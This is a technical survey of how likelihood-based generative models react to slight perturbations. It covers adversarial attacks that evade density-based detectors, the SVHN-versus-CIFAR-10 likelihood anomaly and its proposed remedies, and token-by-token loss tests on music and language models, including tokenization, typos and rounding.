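A generative classifier learns a separate density for each class and chooses the class that best explains a new input. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, prove that even a nearly perfect model is not guaranteed to resist attacks, although it could reject any input that is improbable under every class.

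The proof constructs a counterexample with two equally common classes in a high-dimensional space. Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small fraction λ₁ lies inside the ball. Nearly all of class B lies between radii 2 and 3, and a far smaller fraction λ₂ lies inside the ball. An input inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class A.

The model's distribution for class B is exactly right. For class A, the model spreads probability evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions almost all of that volume is in the shell, so the distribution for class A is nearly right too, but it gives the ball far too little probability. The model therefore assigns inputs inside the ball to class B. An attacker can take a correctly classified input from the shell and move it slightly inwards, and the model will classify it as B with high confidence,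 although its true class is still A.

With 200 dimensions, a shell 0.1 thick, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.00001, the KL divergence between the model and the data is below 0.02 nats in both directions. An input inside the ball has a 99% chance of belonging to class A, but the model gives class B a probability of 99.95%. Almost half of all inputs lie in the shell and are vulnerable to the attack. The attack also raises the model's density about 1,900-fold, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs accepts the perturbed input.

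The result depends on high-dimensional data arranged in a particular way, and it does not show that photographs are arranged like this. It also applies only to detectors that reject inputs with low likelihood. In the example, a detector that also rejected inputs with unusually high density would catch every attack, but it would wrongly reject about 0.05% of genuine inputs.

Fetaya and colleagues also attacked classifiers based on Glow, with a detector that rejected inputs whose NLL exceeded a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could change colour values by a root-mean-square average of about 0.6 grey levels. A gradient-based attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded on at most 6% of images. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions, succeeded on 100%, so testing with the gradient-based attack alone would have made the detector seem strong.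 On MNIST, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of images and the boundary attack on none.

The boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image being attacked, so Fetaya and colleagues tested blends of two real images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed the detector, which rejected 21% of real test images. On MNIST, the blends passed all the way from one image to the other for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. The boundary attack on CIFAR-10 therefore had a path along which the likelihood never fell low enough for the detector to reject the image.

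## Checking whether likelihood rankings survive slight noise

Many uses of a likelihood model, including anomaly detection, depend only on the order of its scores, which would not change if every NLL rose by 1,000 bits. But noise raises the NLL of smooth images more than that of textured ones, so the order can change. The average rise in NLL doesn't show whether it has, so the order needs a separate test.

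The best-known ranking failure appears without any added noise. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN's averaged 2.389, so the model assigned higher likelihood to SVHN by about 3,300 bits per image. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same anomaly, and Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found it independently in *WAIC, but Why?*. However, Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

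A Glow model trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN's test images. The CIFAR-10 model's mismatch with SVHN is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. SVHN images still score well because they are simple and have low entropy. This anomaly may be mostly a problem with images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) seeks to explain why it is rare in tabular data.

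### A test of the order

The test compares familiar images, which come from the same source as the training data, with unfamiliar ones.

1. Prepare both sets with the same resizing and file conversion.
2. Make a noisy copy of each set at the same noise strength, score all four sets and plot the four distributions of NLL.
3. Compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) with noise on neither set, on each set alone and on both. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher NLL than a random familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the order is backwards.
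4. Within each set, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the clean and noisy scores. This is the ordinary correlation after replacing each score with its rank.
5. Choose a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of clean familiar images, and count how many images it rejects in each of the four sets.
6. Repeat at several noise strengths, starting below one grey level, and note where the AUROC crosses 0.5.

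Noise can change the AUROC substantially without changing the rank correlation. Suppose three familiar images have NLLs of 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8 bits per dimension, and three unfamiliar ones have 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. The AUROC is 0 because every unfamiliar image has a lower NLL than every familiar one. If noise adds 1.5 to each unfamiliar image's NLL and leaves the familiar ones unchanged, the unfamiliar scores become 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1. The unfamiliar image now has the higher NLL in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The rank correlation between the unfamiliar images' scores before and after noise is still 1 because their order hasn't changed.

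### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density around a point x₀ by its slope and curvature. If the training distribution p* and another distribution q both have their mean at x₀, the slope terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

The matrices Σ hold the variances and covariances of the pixel values. Near a peak, the curvature ∇² log p is negative, so data that vary less around the peak have a higher average log-density.

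They then worked out the formula for constant-volume Glow, a version whose stretching term is the same for every image. In their derivation, only the variance of each colour channel matters. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with values scaled to between 0 and 1, the variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN, which the paper says "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, has the lower variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned.

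Several observations fit this account. Constant-volume Glow showed the anomaly, the gap persisted throughout the training of ordinary Glow, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not remove it. Moving pixel values towards middle grey (128), which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets. But this also reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low variance from that of smoothness.

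### A reversal from 1.6 grey levels of noise

Lu and colleagues used their reversal of Glow's ranking to test the variance account. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN and left CIFAR-10 clean.

The paper gives the variance of this noise as 0.0064, which would mean a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels, but 0.0064 is probably the standard deviation itself. Independent noise adds its variance to that of the pixels, so a noise variance of 0.0064 would have raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to about 0.0566. Lu and colleagues report a rise to only 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels.

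Noise this slight could plausibly cause the reversal. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02 and scored the noisy images under Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels.

Entropy makes a reversal unavoidable at about that strength. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s grey levels has an entropy of

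$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e s^2) \text{ bits per value}$$

and the noisy images have at least as much entropy as the noise alone. At s = 2.67, or 0.0105 on the scale from 0 to 1, this is 3.46 bits, Glow's average on clean CIFAR-10. With any stronger noise, no density model could give the house numbers a better average than that. A reversal there reveals nothing about Glow in particular. At 1.6 grey levels the noise has an entropy of only about 2.75 bits, so this bound does not force a reversal, and the result is more informative about the model. A tester should calculate this limit before choosing the noise strengths.

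### What the reversal refutes

CIFAR-10's pixel variance is 0.06262, about 0.0124 higher than SVHN's. The ranking flipped even though the noise closed only roughly 0.3% of that gap. Even noise of the printed size would have closed only about half of it. Differences in pixel variance therefore cannot explain the ranking.

Lu and colleagues go further and reject the second-order approximation as too coarse. Their experiment does not show this, because the full formula uses covariances as well as variances. Slight noise barely changes the total variance, but it can greatly increase the variance in narrow directions, where the curvature is greatest.

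The reversal also occurs in a Gaussian model of two neighbouring pixels, for which the second-order formula is exact. In this example, familiar images have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and a correlation of 0.999 between the two pixels, and the model fits them perfectly. Unfamiliar images have a standard deviation of 45 and a correlation of 0.9995. The noise has a variance of 2.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.6 grey levels. The table shows how far the average NLL is above its value at the peak, in nats.

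| Images | Variance of each pixel | Average NLL above the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clean | 2,500 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar, clean | 2,025 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar, noisy | 2,027.5 | 1.11 |
| Familiar, noisy | 2,502.5 | 1.50 |

The unfamiliar images' log-likelihood is 0.39 nats higher when both sets are clean or both are noisy, but lower when only the unfamiliar images are noisy, although their pixel variance has hardly changed. A Gaussian model's log-likelihood has the same curvature everywhere, so equal noise lowers every dataset's average by the same amount. Glow's curvature can vary from image to image, so equal noise could affect datasets differently. Lu and colleagues added noise to only one dataset, so their result doesn't show whether the reversal would survive noise on both.

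The anomaly doesn't require a neural network either. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. It assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images in almost every comparison, giving an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting SVHN as outliers.

The derivation for constant-volume Glow also leaves out the stretching term that almost determines the ranking in ordinary Glow. A flow can still be sensitive to noise when that term is fixed. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) found that constant-volume Glow maps images of fine-grained noise extremely far from the centre of its simple density.

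### Simple images and blurred images

The higher density assigned to SVHN is one case of a wider tendency to assign higher density to simple images. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's test images by estimated density and by two measures of simplicity, a small JPEG file and small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the Spearman correlation between density and each measure. A positive value means simpler images get higher density. iGPT predicts pixels in sequence. I-JEPA learns to represent images but does not generate them, so Lu and colleagues derived a density estimate from its internal geometry.

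| Model | Small JPEG file | Small brightness differences |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Simple training images do not explain why simple test images get higher likelihoods. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and the new ranking of the test images had a correlation of 1.00 with the old one. After training on a single complex image, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.89. It was already 0.48 for untrained Glow, so part of the ranking comes from the model's design. PixelCNN++ also kept its ranking after training on the 10%, but after training on the single image the correlation was only 0.13.

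Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, varied image complexity directly. They took images of random pixels, averaged them over blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and enlarged the results to the original size. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to the images with larger blocks, although none of the images resembles a photograph.

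Blurring has a similar effect on real photographs. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) used a diffusion model to compute the likelihood of 256 × 256-pixel face photographs at seven blur settings, including no blur, with 192 images at each. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the image's information content, measured by PNG file size. The correlation is probably weaker among ordinary photographs, because the blur settings were chosen to span a huge range of detail. The two strongest settings also change an image far more than a slight perturbation would.

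When Karczewski and colleagues also steered the sampler towards high density, it produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures that scored better than regular samples, even though the training data contained no cartoons. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the parts of the evidence lower bound that come from low noise levels, where a diffusion model handles fine detail.

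A perfect model can behave this way too. Under a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the mean image's log-likelihood is on average 0.72 bits per dimension higher than a random sample's, yet samples almost never fall near the mean. Blurring removes fine variation, which moves an image towards the mean in many directions where the data varies little. A higher likelihood therefore doesn't necessarily mean an image is more typical of the data.

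### Typicality tests

If typical images don't have the highest likelihood, a detector can reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It compares the average NLL of a batch of inputs with an estimate of the model's entropy and rejects the batch if they differ too much. Serrà and colleagues point out that this requires a batch of inputs of the same type, whereas many detectors have to judge one image at a time.

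Wang and colleagues tried a version for single images, which measures how far an image's likelihood is from the median likelihood of familiar images. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it for CelebA from 0.88 to 0.77.

A two-sided test may miss slightly noisy house numbers that it caught when they were clean. Under Glow, clean house numbers average 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 images average 3.46. Adding noise raises the house numbers' average, which has to pass through 3.46 before the ranking reverses. Around that point, their scores look typical of CIFAR-10. Testing only clean and very noisy images would skip this range.

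Choi and colleagues instead trained five models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, which penalizes images whose likelihood varies across models. This score detected SVHN well. Their own Gaussian example suggested that it should not be able to tell typical points from atypical ones, and they did not explain why it worked anyway.

### Complexity corrections

Serrà and colleagues subtract an estimate of the image's complexity from its NLL:

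$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here L(x) is the length of the image after lossless compression, and both terms are in bits per dimension. S is high when a general-purpose compressor is more efficient, relative to the model, on this image than on familiar images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

The correction works less well when the two sets of images are similarly complex. With PixelCNN++, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in other categories, only from 0.526 to 0.535, and lowered it for a set of small ImageNet photographs from 0.642 to 0.589. With Glow, CIFAR-100 reached 0.736. But Serrà and colleagues compared every set with the model's training images, and even CIFAR-10's own test images reached 0.618, when the ideal was 0.5. Part of the 0.736 may therefore reflect only whether the model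 had trained on the images.

In 2026, Kim and Yoon compared typicality and complexity scores using ResFlow, another normalizing flow. The table gives the AUROC for four of their ten pairs. "Code distance" measures how far the image's code lies from the sphere where most Gaussian codes fall, and "NLL typicality" measures how far its NLL lies from the usual value. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

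| Training data and unfamiliar data | NLL alone | Complexity correction | Code distance | NLL typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.969 |

All three remedies fix the SVHN anomaly, but each fails on at least one pair for which the NLL alone does better than chance. A tester who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't use this table to choose safely among the remedies.

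Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, as measured by a separate pretrained network, and then uses the flow's likelihood. It reached an AUROC of 0.992 for SVHN. But when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUROC was 0.994, and the pretrained network's similarity score alone reached 0.995. The likelihood contributed nothing on this pair and mainly measured how much noise the method had added.

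Lu and colleagues argue that a complexity correction can improve detection without removing the preference for simple images. Their version, which combines Glow with JPEG size, produced a ranking that correlated 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. This is weak evidence against Serrà and colleagues' method, which uses lossless compressors. JPEG discards detail, so its file sizes may be too small to offset the negative log-likelihood. Lu and colleagues also define JPEG complexity as the negative of file size, and adding that to Glow's log-density would strengthen the preference for simple images.

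None of these results shows whether a complexity correction withstands slight noise. Noise raises both the NLL and the compressed length, and S stays the same only if both rise by the same number of bits. A test of the ranking therefore has to recompress the noisy images rather than reuse the compressed lengths of the clean images.

### Consequences for anomaly detectors

A detector's decision can change without anyone tampering with the input. In this example, which uses invented numbers, one detector accepts any image with an NLL of at most 4.0 bits per dimension. A two-sided detector accepts only images between 2.6 and 4.0. A noisier sensor adds 1.0 bit per dimension, close to the increase exact models showed on CIFAR-10 when every pixel value moved by one level. Compression that smooths away fine detail subtracts 0.9.

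| Image | NLL | One-sided detector | Two-sided detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph | 3.3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Same photograph, noisier sensor | 4.3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Same photograph, after compression | 2.4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| House number | 2.4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Same house number, noisier sensor | 3.4 | Accepts | Accepts |

The noisier sensor causes a false alarm on the familiar photograph and makes the two-sided detector miss the house number. If familiar images have normally distributed scores with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the one-sided detector rejects 4% of them from the original sensor and 77% from the noisier one. Real compression can also add artifacts, such as edges between blocks, so a tester has to measure whether compression raises or lowers the score.

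A hospital may want a detector to flag images from a new sensor, since Wang and colleagues note that X-ray images from different hospitals differ in low-level ways that can affect diagnostic models. But a detector meant to find unfamiliar content needs a threshold based on familiar images from every sensor and file format it will be used on, with false alarms and misses counted separately for each.

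A model with a better likelihood on clean data still needs these checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction. Detection of unfamiliar data improved at every step, even though the fit to familiar data got worse.

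## Disturbing token sequences in images, music and language

In an autoregressive model, changing one token, such as a pixel value, a fragment of audio or a piece of a word, can alter every later prediction. The model computes a separate loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for each token, so a tester can trace the effect of the change along the sequence. Averaging the loss over the whole sequence hides where the effect occurs.

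### Errors that compound during sampling

During training, an autoregressive model predicts each token from a prefix of real data, but during sampling it predicts from tokens it has generated itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this difference exposure bias.

The NLL on clean data reveals little about how a model copes with its own mistakes. The KL divergence between the data and the model splits into one term per token:

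$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim \text{data}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)\right]$$

Every term in the KL divergence averages over prefixes from the data, so predictions after a prefix that never occurs there have no effect on the total. A very small divergence would still guarantee good samples. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event under the model differs from its probability in the data by at most √(KL/2), with the KL divergence in nats. This bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, where it no longer rules anything out, and image models are far above that. On CIFAR-10, the Sparse Transformer scores 0.45 bits per dimension worse than a later model, so its divergence is at least 950 nats per image.

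Suppose a model draws a bad token with probability 0.1% until its first mistake, and with probability 5% afterwards. A sequence of 1,000 tokens then contains about 19 bad tokens on average, compared with one if the probability stayed at 0.1%. Doubling the length roughly triples the average, to about 58.

In this example, Li and Kluger's argument that one slightly wrong pixel makes further mistakes more likely concerns the 5%. The one-bit noise test supports it only in part, because a noisy pixel also has a cost of its own. If only token i changes, the change in log-likelihood splits in two:

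$$\log\frac{p(x')}{p(x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(x'_i \mid x_{<i})}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}}_{\text{the token itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\log\frac{p(x_j \mid x'_{<j})}{p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}}_{\text{later tokens}}$$

In the earlier four-pixel example, raising the second pixel by one adds 4 bits to the negative log-likelihood at that pixel and 1 bit at the next. Only the 1-bit increase reflects changed predictions for later pixels. Li and Kluger report the two increases together.

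Their evidence on sample quality also has more than one possible explanation. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, training with noise improved their network's FID from 46.72 to 12.09, but the noise-trained network also used a different sampler, which draws a noisy image and then removes the noise. Among autoregressive models with ordinary training, the one more sensitive to noise can produce better samples. At π = 0.5, noise raises the Sparse Transformer's NLL more than PixelCNN++'s, yet the Sparse Transformer has the better FID, 37.50 against 55.72. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't refute the argument either.

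A more direct experiment would keep the network and the sampler fixed and vary only the prefix. The model would complete the lower half of many images, starting from a real upper half, the same half with one-bit noise, or a half the model had generated. The tester would judge the first few new rows, before more mistakes accumulate. Poor rows after real upper halves would point to ordinary prediction errors. If the rows were good after real halves but poor after noisy ones, sensitivity to tiny changes would be a likely cause. If they were poor only after generated halves, the cause would be mistakes larger than one-bit noise.

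Li and Kluger completed real half-images, and the completions from their noise-trained model look more realistic than those from the same network with ordinary training. They show this in pictures but did not measure it, and they did not add noise to the given halves.

### A token-by-token test

The same idea works for scores. The tester changes a short span of a real sequence, scores both versions, and plots the difference in loss at each position t:

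$$\Delta_t = -\log p(x'_t \mid x'_{<t}) + \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

1. Choose a position with a long prefix, so that the model has some context to lose.
2. Replace a span of tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Try several lengths, starting with one token.
3. Check that the difference is zero before the span. A later token cannot affect an earlier prediction, so anything beyond rounding error points to a mistake in the code.
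4. Sum the differences inside the span and after it separately. After the span, the model scores identical tokens in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the changed context.
5. As a control, replace the span with a real excerpt of the same length from another sequence.
6. Repeat at many positions in many sequences, and plot the spread as well as the average.

If the tester changes a sound recording rather than its tokens, the program that converts sound into tokens may also alter tokens just outside the changed span. The tester should compare the token sequences from the original and changed recordings before attributing those differences to the model.

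### Noise that lowers the loss of music models

In *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test on MusicGen, a family of models that generate music from audio tokens. Each clip lasted 15 seconds, or 750 tokens of 20 milliseconds each. Starting five seconds in, they replaced between 5 and 200 tokens with white noise, matching its loudness to the music. They used 20 songs from MusicGen's training set, 140 clips generated by the smallest MusicGen model and 78 classical pieces from outside the training data.

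Short noise hardly changed the average loss, and longer noise lowered it. This pattern held for all four MusicGen models, which range from 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters, and for all three kinds of music. Across about 78 combinations of model, music and noise length, the correlation between noise length and change in loss was below −0.85. The combinations reuse the same clips, so the results are not independent. On YuE, another music model, longer noise again lowered the loss for training songs and classical pieces. For YuE's own clips, noise lowered the loss at every length, but without a clear trend.

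The loss curves have three stages. When the noise starts, the loss peaks for about five tokens, or a tenth of a second. It then drops below the loss of the original music and stays low until the noise ends, a stage that Li and colleagues call assimilation. In the third stage, which they call recovery, the music returns and the loss fluctuates around its original level.

An earlier draft by Li, Liu and Wang gives the average change at each stage. For one model, the loss per token rises by 0.79 in the peak, falls by 1.50 during assimilation and rises by 0.04 during recovery. The table applies these figures to a 750-token clip, but the result is approximate because the figures are averages over different noise lengths.

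| Noise length | Peak, total | Assimilation, total | Recovery, total | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | +4 | 0 | +20 | +0.03 |
| 50 tokens | +4 | −68 | +18 | −0.06 |
| 200 tokens | +4 | −293 | +12 | −0.37 |

A four-second burst of noise therefore makes the clip look more probable, even though the loss rises when the noise begins. A tester who looked only at the average would miss the damage or take it for an improvement.

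A fall in loss doesn't by itself prove that the model is wrong. Adding independent noise to whole-number data cannot lower its entropy, but here the noise replaces the music. If white noise tokens are easier to predict than music tokens, a correct model of both would also have a lower loss on the noise. Li and colleagues explain the low loss this way. Their result is strong evidence for their main point, that average loss should not be used to measure musical quality.

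Li and colleagues confirmed the stages with a program that smooths the curve and places a boundary where the difference crosses zero for five tokens in a row. This method almost guarantees a positive peak followed by a negative stretch, so the signs of the averages are only weak evidence for the stages. The sizes of the averages and the durations of the stages are more informative.

They call the whole pattern the "Context Amnesia Effect" because the model seems to lose access to the music before the noise. The curves alone don't establish this. During the noise, the earlier music may be of little use for predicting the next token. After the noise, the loss might return to its original level because the model uses the earlier music or because it adapts to the new music. To distinguish these two explanations, one could delete the music before the noise and score the music after it again. If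 the loss stayed the same, the model had not been using the earlier music.

Shuffling also reveals this weakness. Li and colleagues rearranged segments of 1 to 200 tokens. Short shuffles produced a sharp spike in loss, while long ones left the average loss close to its original level, although they disrupted the form of the piece far more.

Comparing average losses between kinds of music is also misleading. In the earlier draft, one MusicGen model had an average loss of 4.19 on the unfamiliar classical pieces and 5.41 on music from its own training set, with standard deviations across pieces of 1.01 and 0.83. The other three models also had lower average losses on the classical pieces. The unfamiliar data may be easier to predict, as with house numbers under Glow.

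Li and colleagues connect their results to exposure bias. The connection is plausible but indirect, because white noise is unlike the mistakes a model makes when it generates music, which are tokens with a reasonable probability under the model. A closer test would be to replace the noise with a passage sampled from the model, then score the real music that follows.

### Typos, spaces and alternative tokenizations

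In text, a small change in spelling can greatly change the meaning. Changing "now" to "not" replaces one letter but may reverse a sentence's meaning. A tester should therefore group edits by what they leave unchanged.

| Edit | Do the characters change? | Does the meaning change? | Effect on a correct model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tokenization | No | No | None, if the score covers all tokenizations |
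| Typo or extra space | Yes | Usually not | Usually a fall, because the edited text is rarer |
| Different word | Yes | Usually | A rise or a fall |

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, this method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. Applying these merges to a text always gives the same result, called its canonical tokenization. But the vocabulary allows many other tokenizations, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. For example, a vocabulary containing "c", "a", "t", "ca", "at" and "cat" allows four tokenizations of the word "cat". *The Tokens Remember* (2026) points out that different tokenizations of the same string lead to different computations inside the model.

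The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, but evaluators usually score only the canonical one. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that this leaves out some probability, because a model also assigns a small probability to each of the other tokenizations. The canonical NLL is therefore an upper bound on the string's NLL, and an edit can change the gap between them.

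Suppose the canonical tokenization of a phrase has a probability of 0.01 and all the others together have 0.0005, and a typo lowers these to 0.0001 and 0.00005. The canonical NLL rises by 6.64 bits, but the string's NLL rises by only 6.13, so about half a bit of the canonical increase comes from the wider gap between the two NLLs.

A tokenization test needs a different measure. Language models train on canonical tokenizations only, so even a perfect model could give an alternative one a probability of zero. A low score for the unusual tokens is no fault in itself. The more useful question is whether they disturb what comes next. For a prompt with canonical tokens t and alternative tokens t′, the tester can score one fixed continuation y after both:

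$$\Delta = -\log p(y \mid t') + \log p(y \mid t)$$

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a good way to choose t′. It compares the canonical tokenization with random ones and with one token per character. It gives every tokenization an equal chance by drawing each token in proportion to the number of ways to tokenize the rest of the string. For "cat", the first token is "c" half the time, because two of the four tokenizations begin with it. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models are robust to alternative tokenizations on practical tasks, while the 2026 paper concludes that robustness differs between languages.

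Those results show how models respond to a prompt, not how many bits the score changes, and the same is true of recent work on typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos in 1 to 16 tokens lowered accuracy, though less in larger models. It tested each model only on questions the model had answered correctly without typos, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. A change in accuracy can't be converted into bits, because a model may keep the right answer while that answer's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, or switch to a wrong answer after a tiny change in probability.

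A typo can disturb a model by changing how a word is split into tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". Tokenizers with whole-word tokens tended to be more vulnerable to such noise than those with smaller pieces. Removing a space can also break up familiar tokens.

Typos can split text into more tokens, which makes the average loss per token unreliable for comparing clean and perturbed text. Suppose a clean sentence has 20 tokens and an NLL of 60 bits, or 3 bits per token. A copy with many typos has 40 tokens and an NLL of 100 bits, or 2.5 bits per token. The copy has a lower average even though its total NLL is 40 bits higher. A tester should report total bits, or divide both totals by the number of characters in the clean text.

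Even a correct model would produce some of the extra bits. If a typo replaces one random letter in a 50-letter sentence with one of five neighbouring keys, there are 250 possible typos, which accounts for about 8 bits. If only one sentence in 100 contains a typo, that adds another 6.6 bits. A correct model could therefore score the misspelled sentence about 15 bits worse than the clean one, and only a larger rise would be evidence of a mismatch.

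A tester can separate the effect of unfamiliar tokens from that of wrong letters by applying retokenization and typos to the same prompts. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this with the same model and generation settings for both. Its typos double a letter or replace it with one from a neighbouring key. On programming tasks, they appear only in the written description, so they cannot break the code. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each version of the prompt would turn this design into a likelihood test.

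Results for edits that change the meaning need to be reported separately. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the content words of logic problems with invented ones while keeping the logical structure. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average NLL in bits per token, rose from about 10 to about 30, an increase of 1.58 bits per token. This increase should not count as oversensitivity, because invented words are rarer than English ones.

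### How rounding changes a word

Rounding error is the smallest perturbation a tester will encounter, and it occurs even when the text is unchanged. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 256 is 258. The order of addition can therefore change the result. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is rounded away, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on how many requests they process together.

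Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. It involves no random draws, but rounding differences can still change the text it produces. If rounding moves every logit by at most e, the chosen token can change only if the top two logits are within 2e of each other. The log-probability of any fixed token changes by at most 2e nats, regardless of the gap between the top two logits.

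Near-ties can matter even when they are rare. If each step independently has a 0.2% chance of a margin below 2e, a 1,000-token answer has an 86% chance of containing at least one such step.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly changed the numerical vectors that represent a prompt in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared the outputs under greedy decoding. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

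Another experiment limited how many previous tokens the model could use. With a window of one token, the disturbance could not spread. With very small windows, the runs separated almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed together because identical new tokens pushed the changed prompt out of the window. With large windows, the changed prompt remained in the window and the runs separated later. This is good evidence that attention, the mechanism through which a token uses earlier ones, carries the disturbance forward.

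Jaca and colleagues describe this as chaos. In a textbook chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially, but exponential curves fit the data in their study poorly because the distance jumps when a token changes. The number of tokens before the first difference is therefore more useful to a tester than an estimated growth rate.

### Stable, chaotic and signal-dominated changes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured what happens to even smaller changes. They altered the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and compared the final internal states. The result depended on the size of the change, with three regimes:

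- In the stable regime, the change is too small to survive rounding, and the output is identical down to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, but rounding errors outweigh it. The output jumps by an amount that has little to do with the direction of the change.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change outweighs the rounding errors, and the output responds roughly as the model's derivatives predict.

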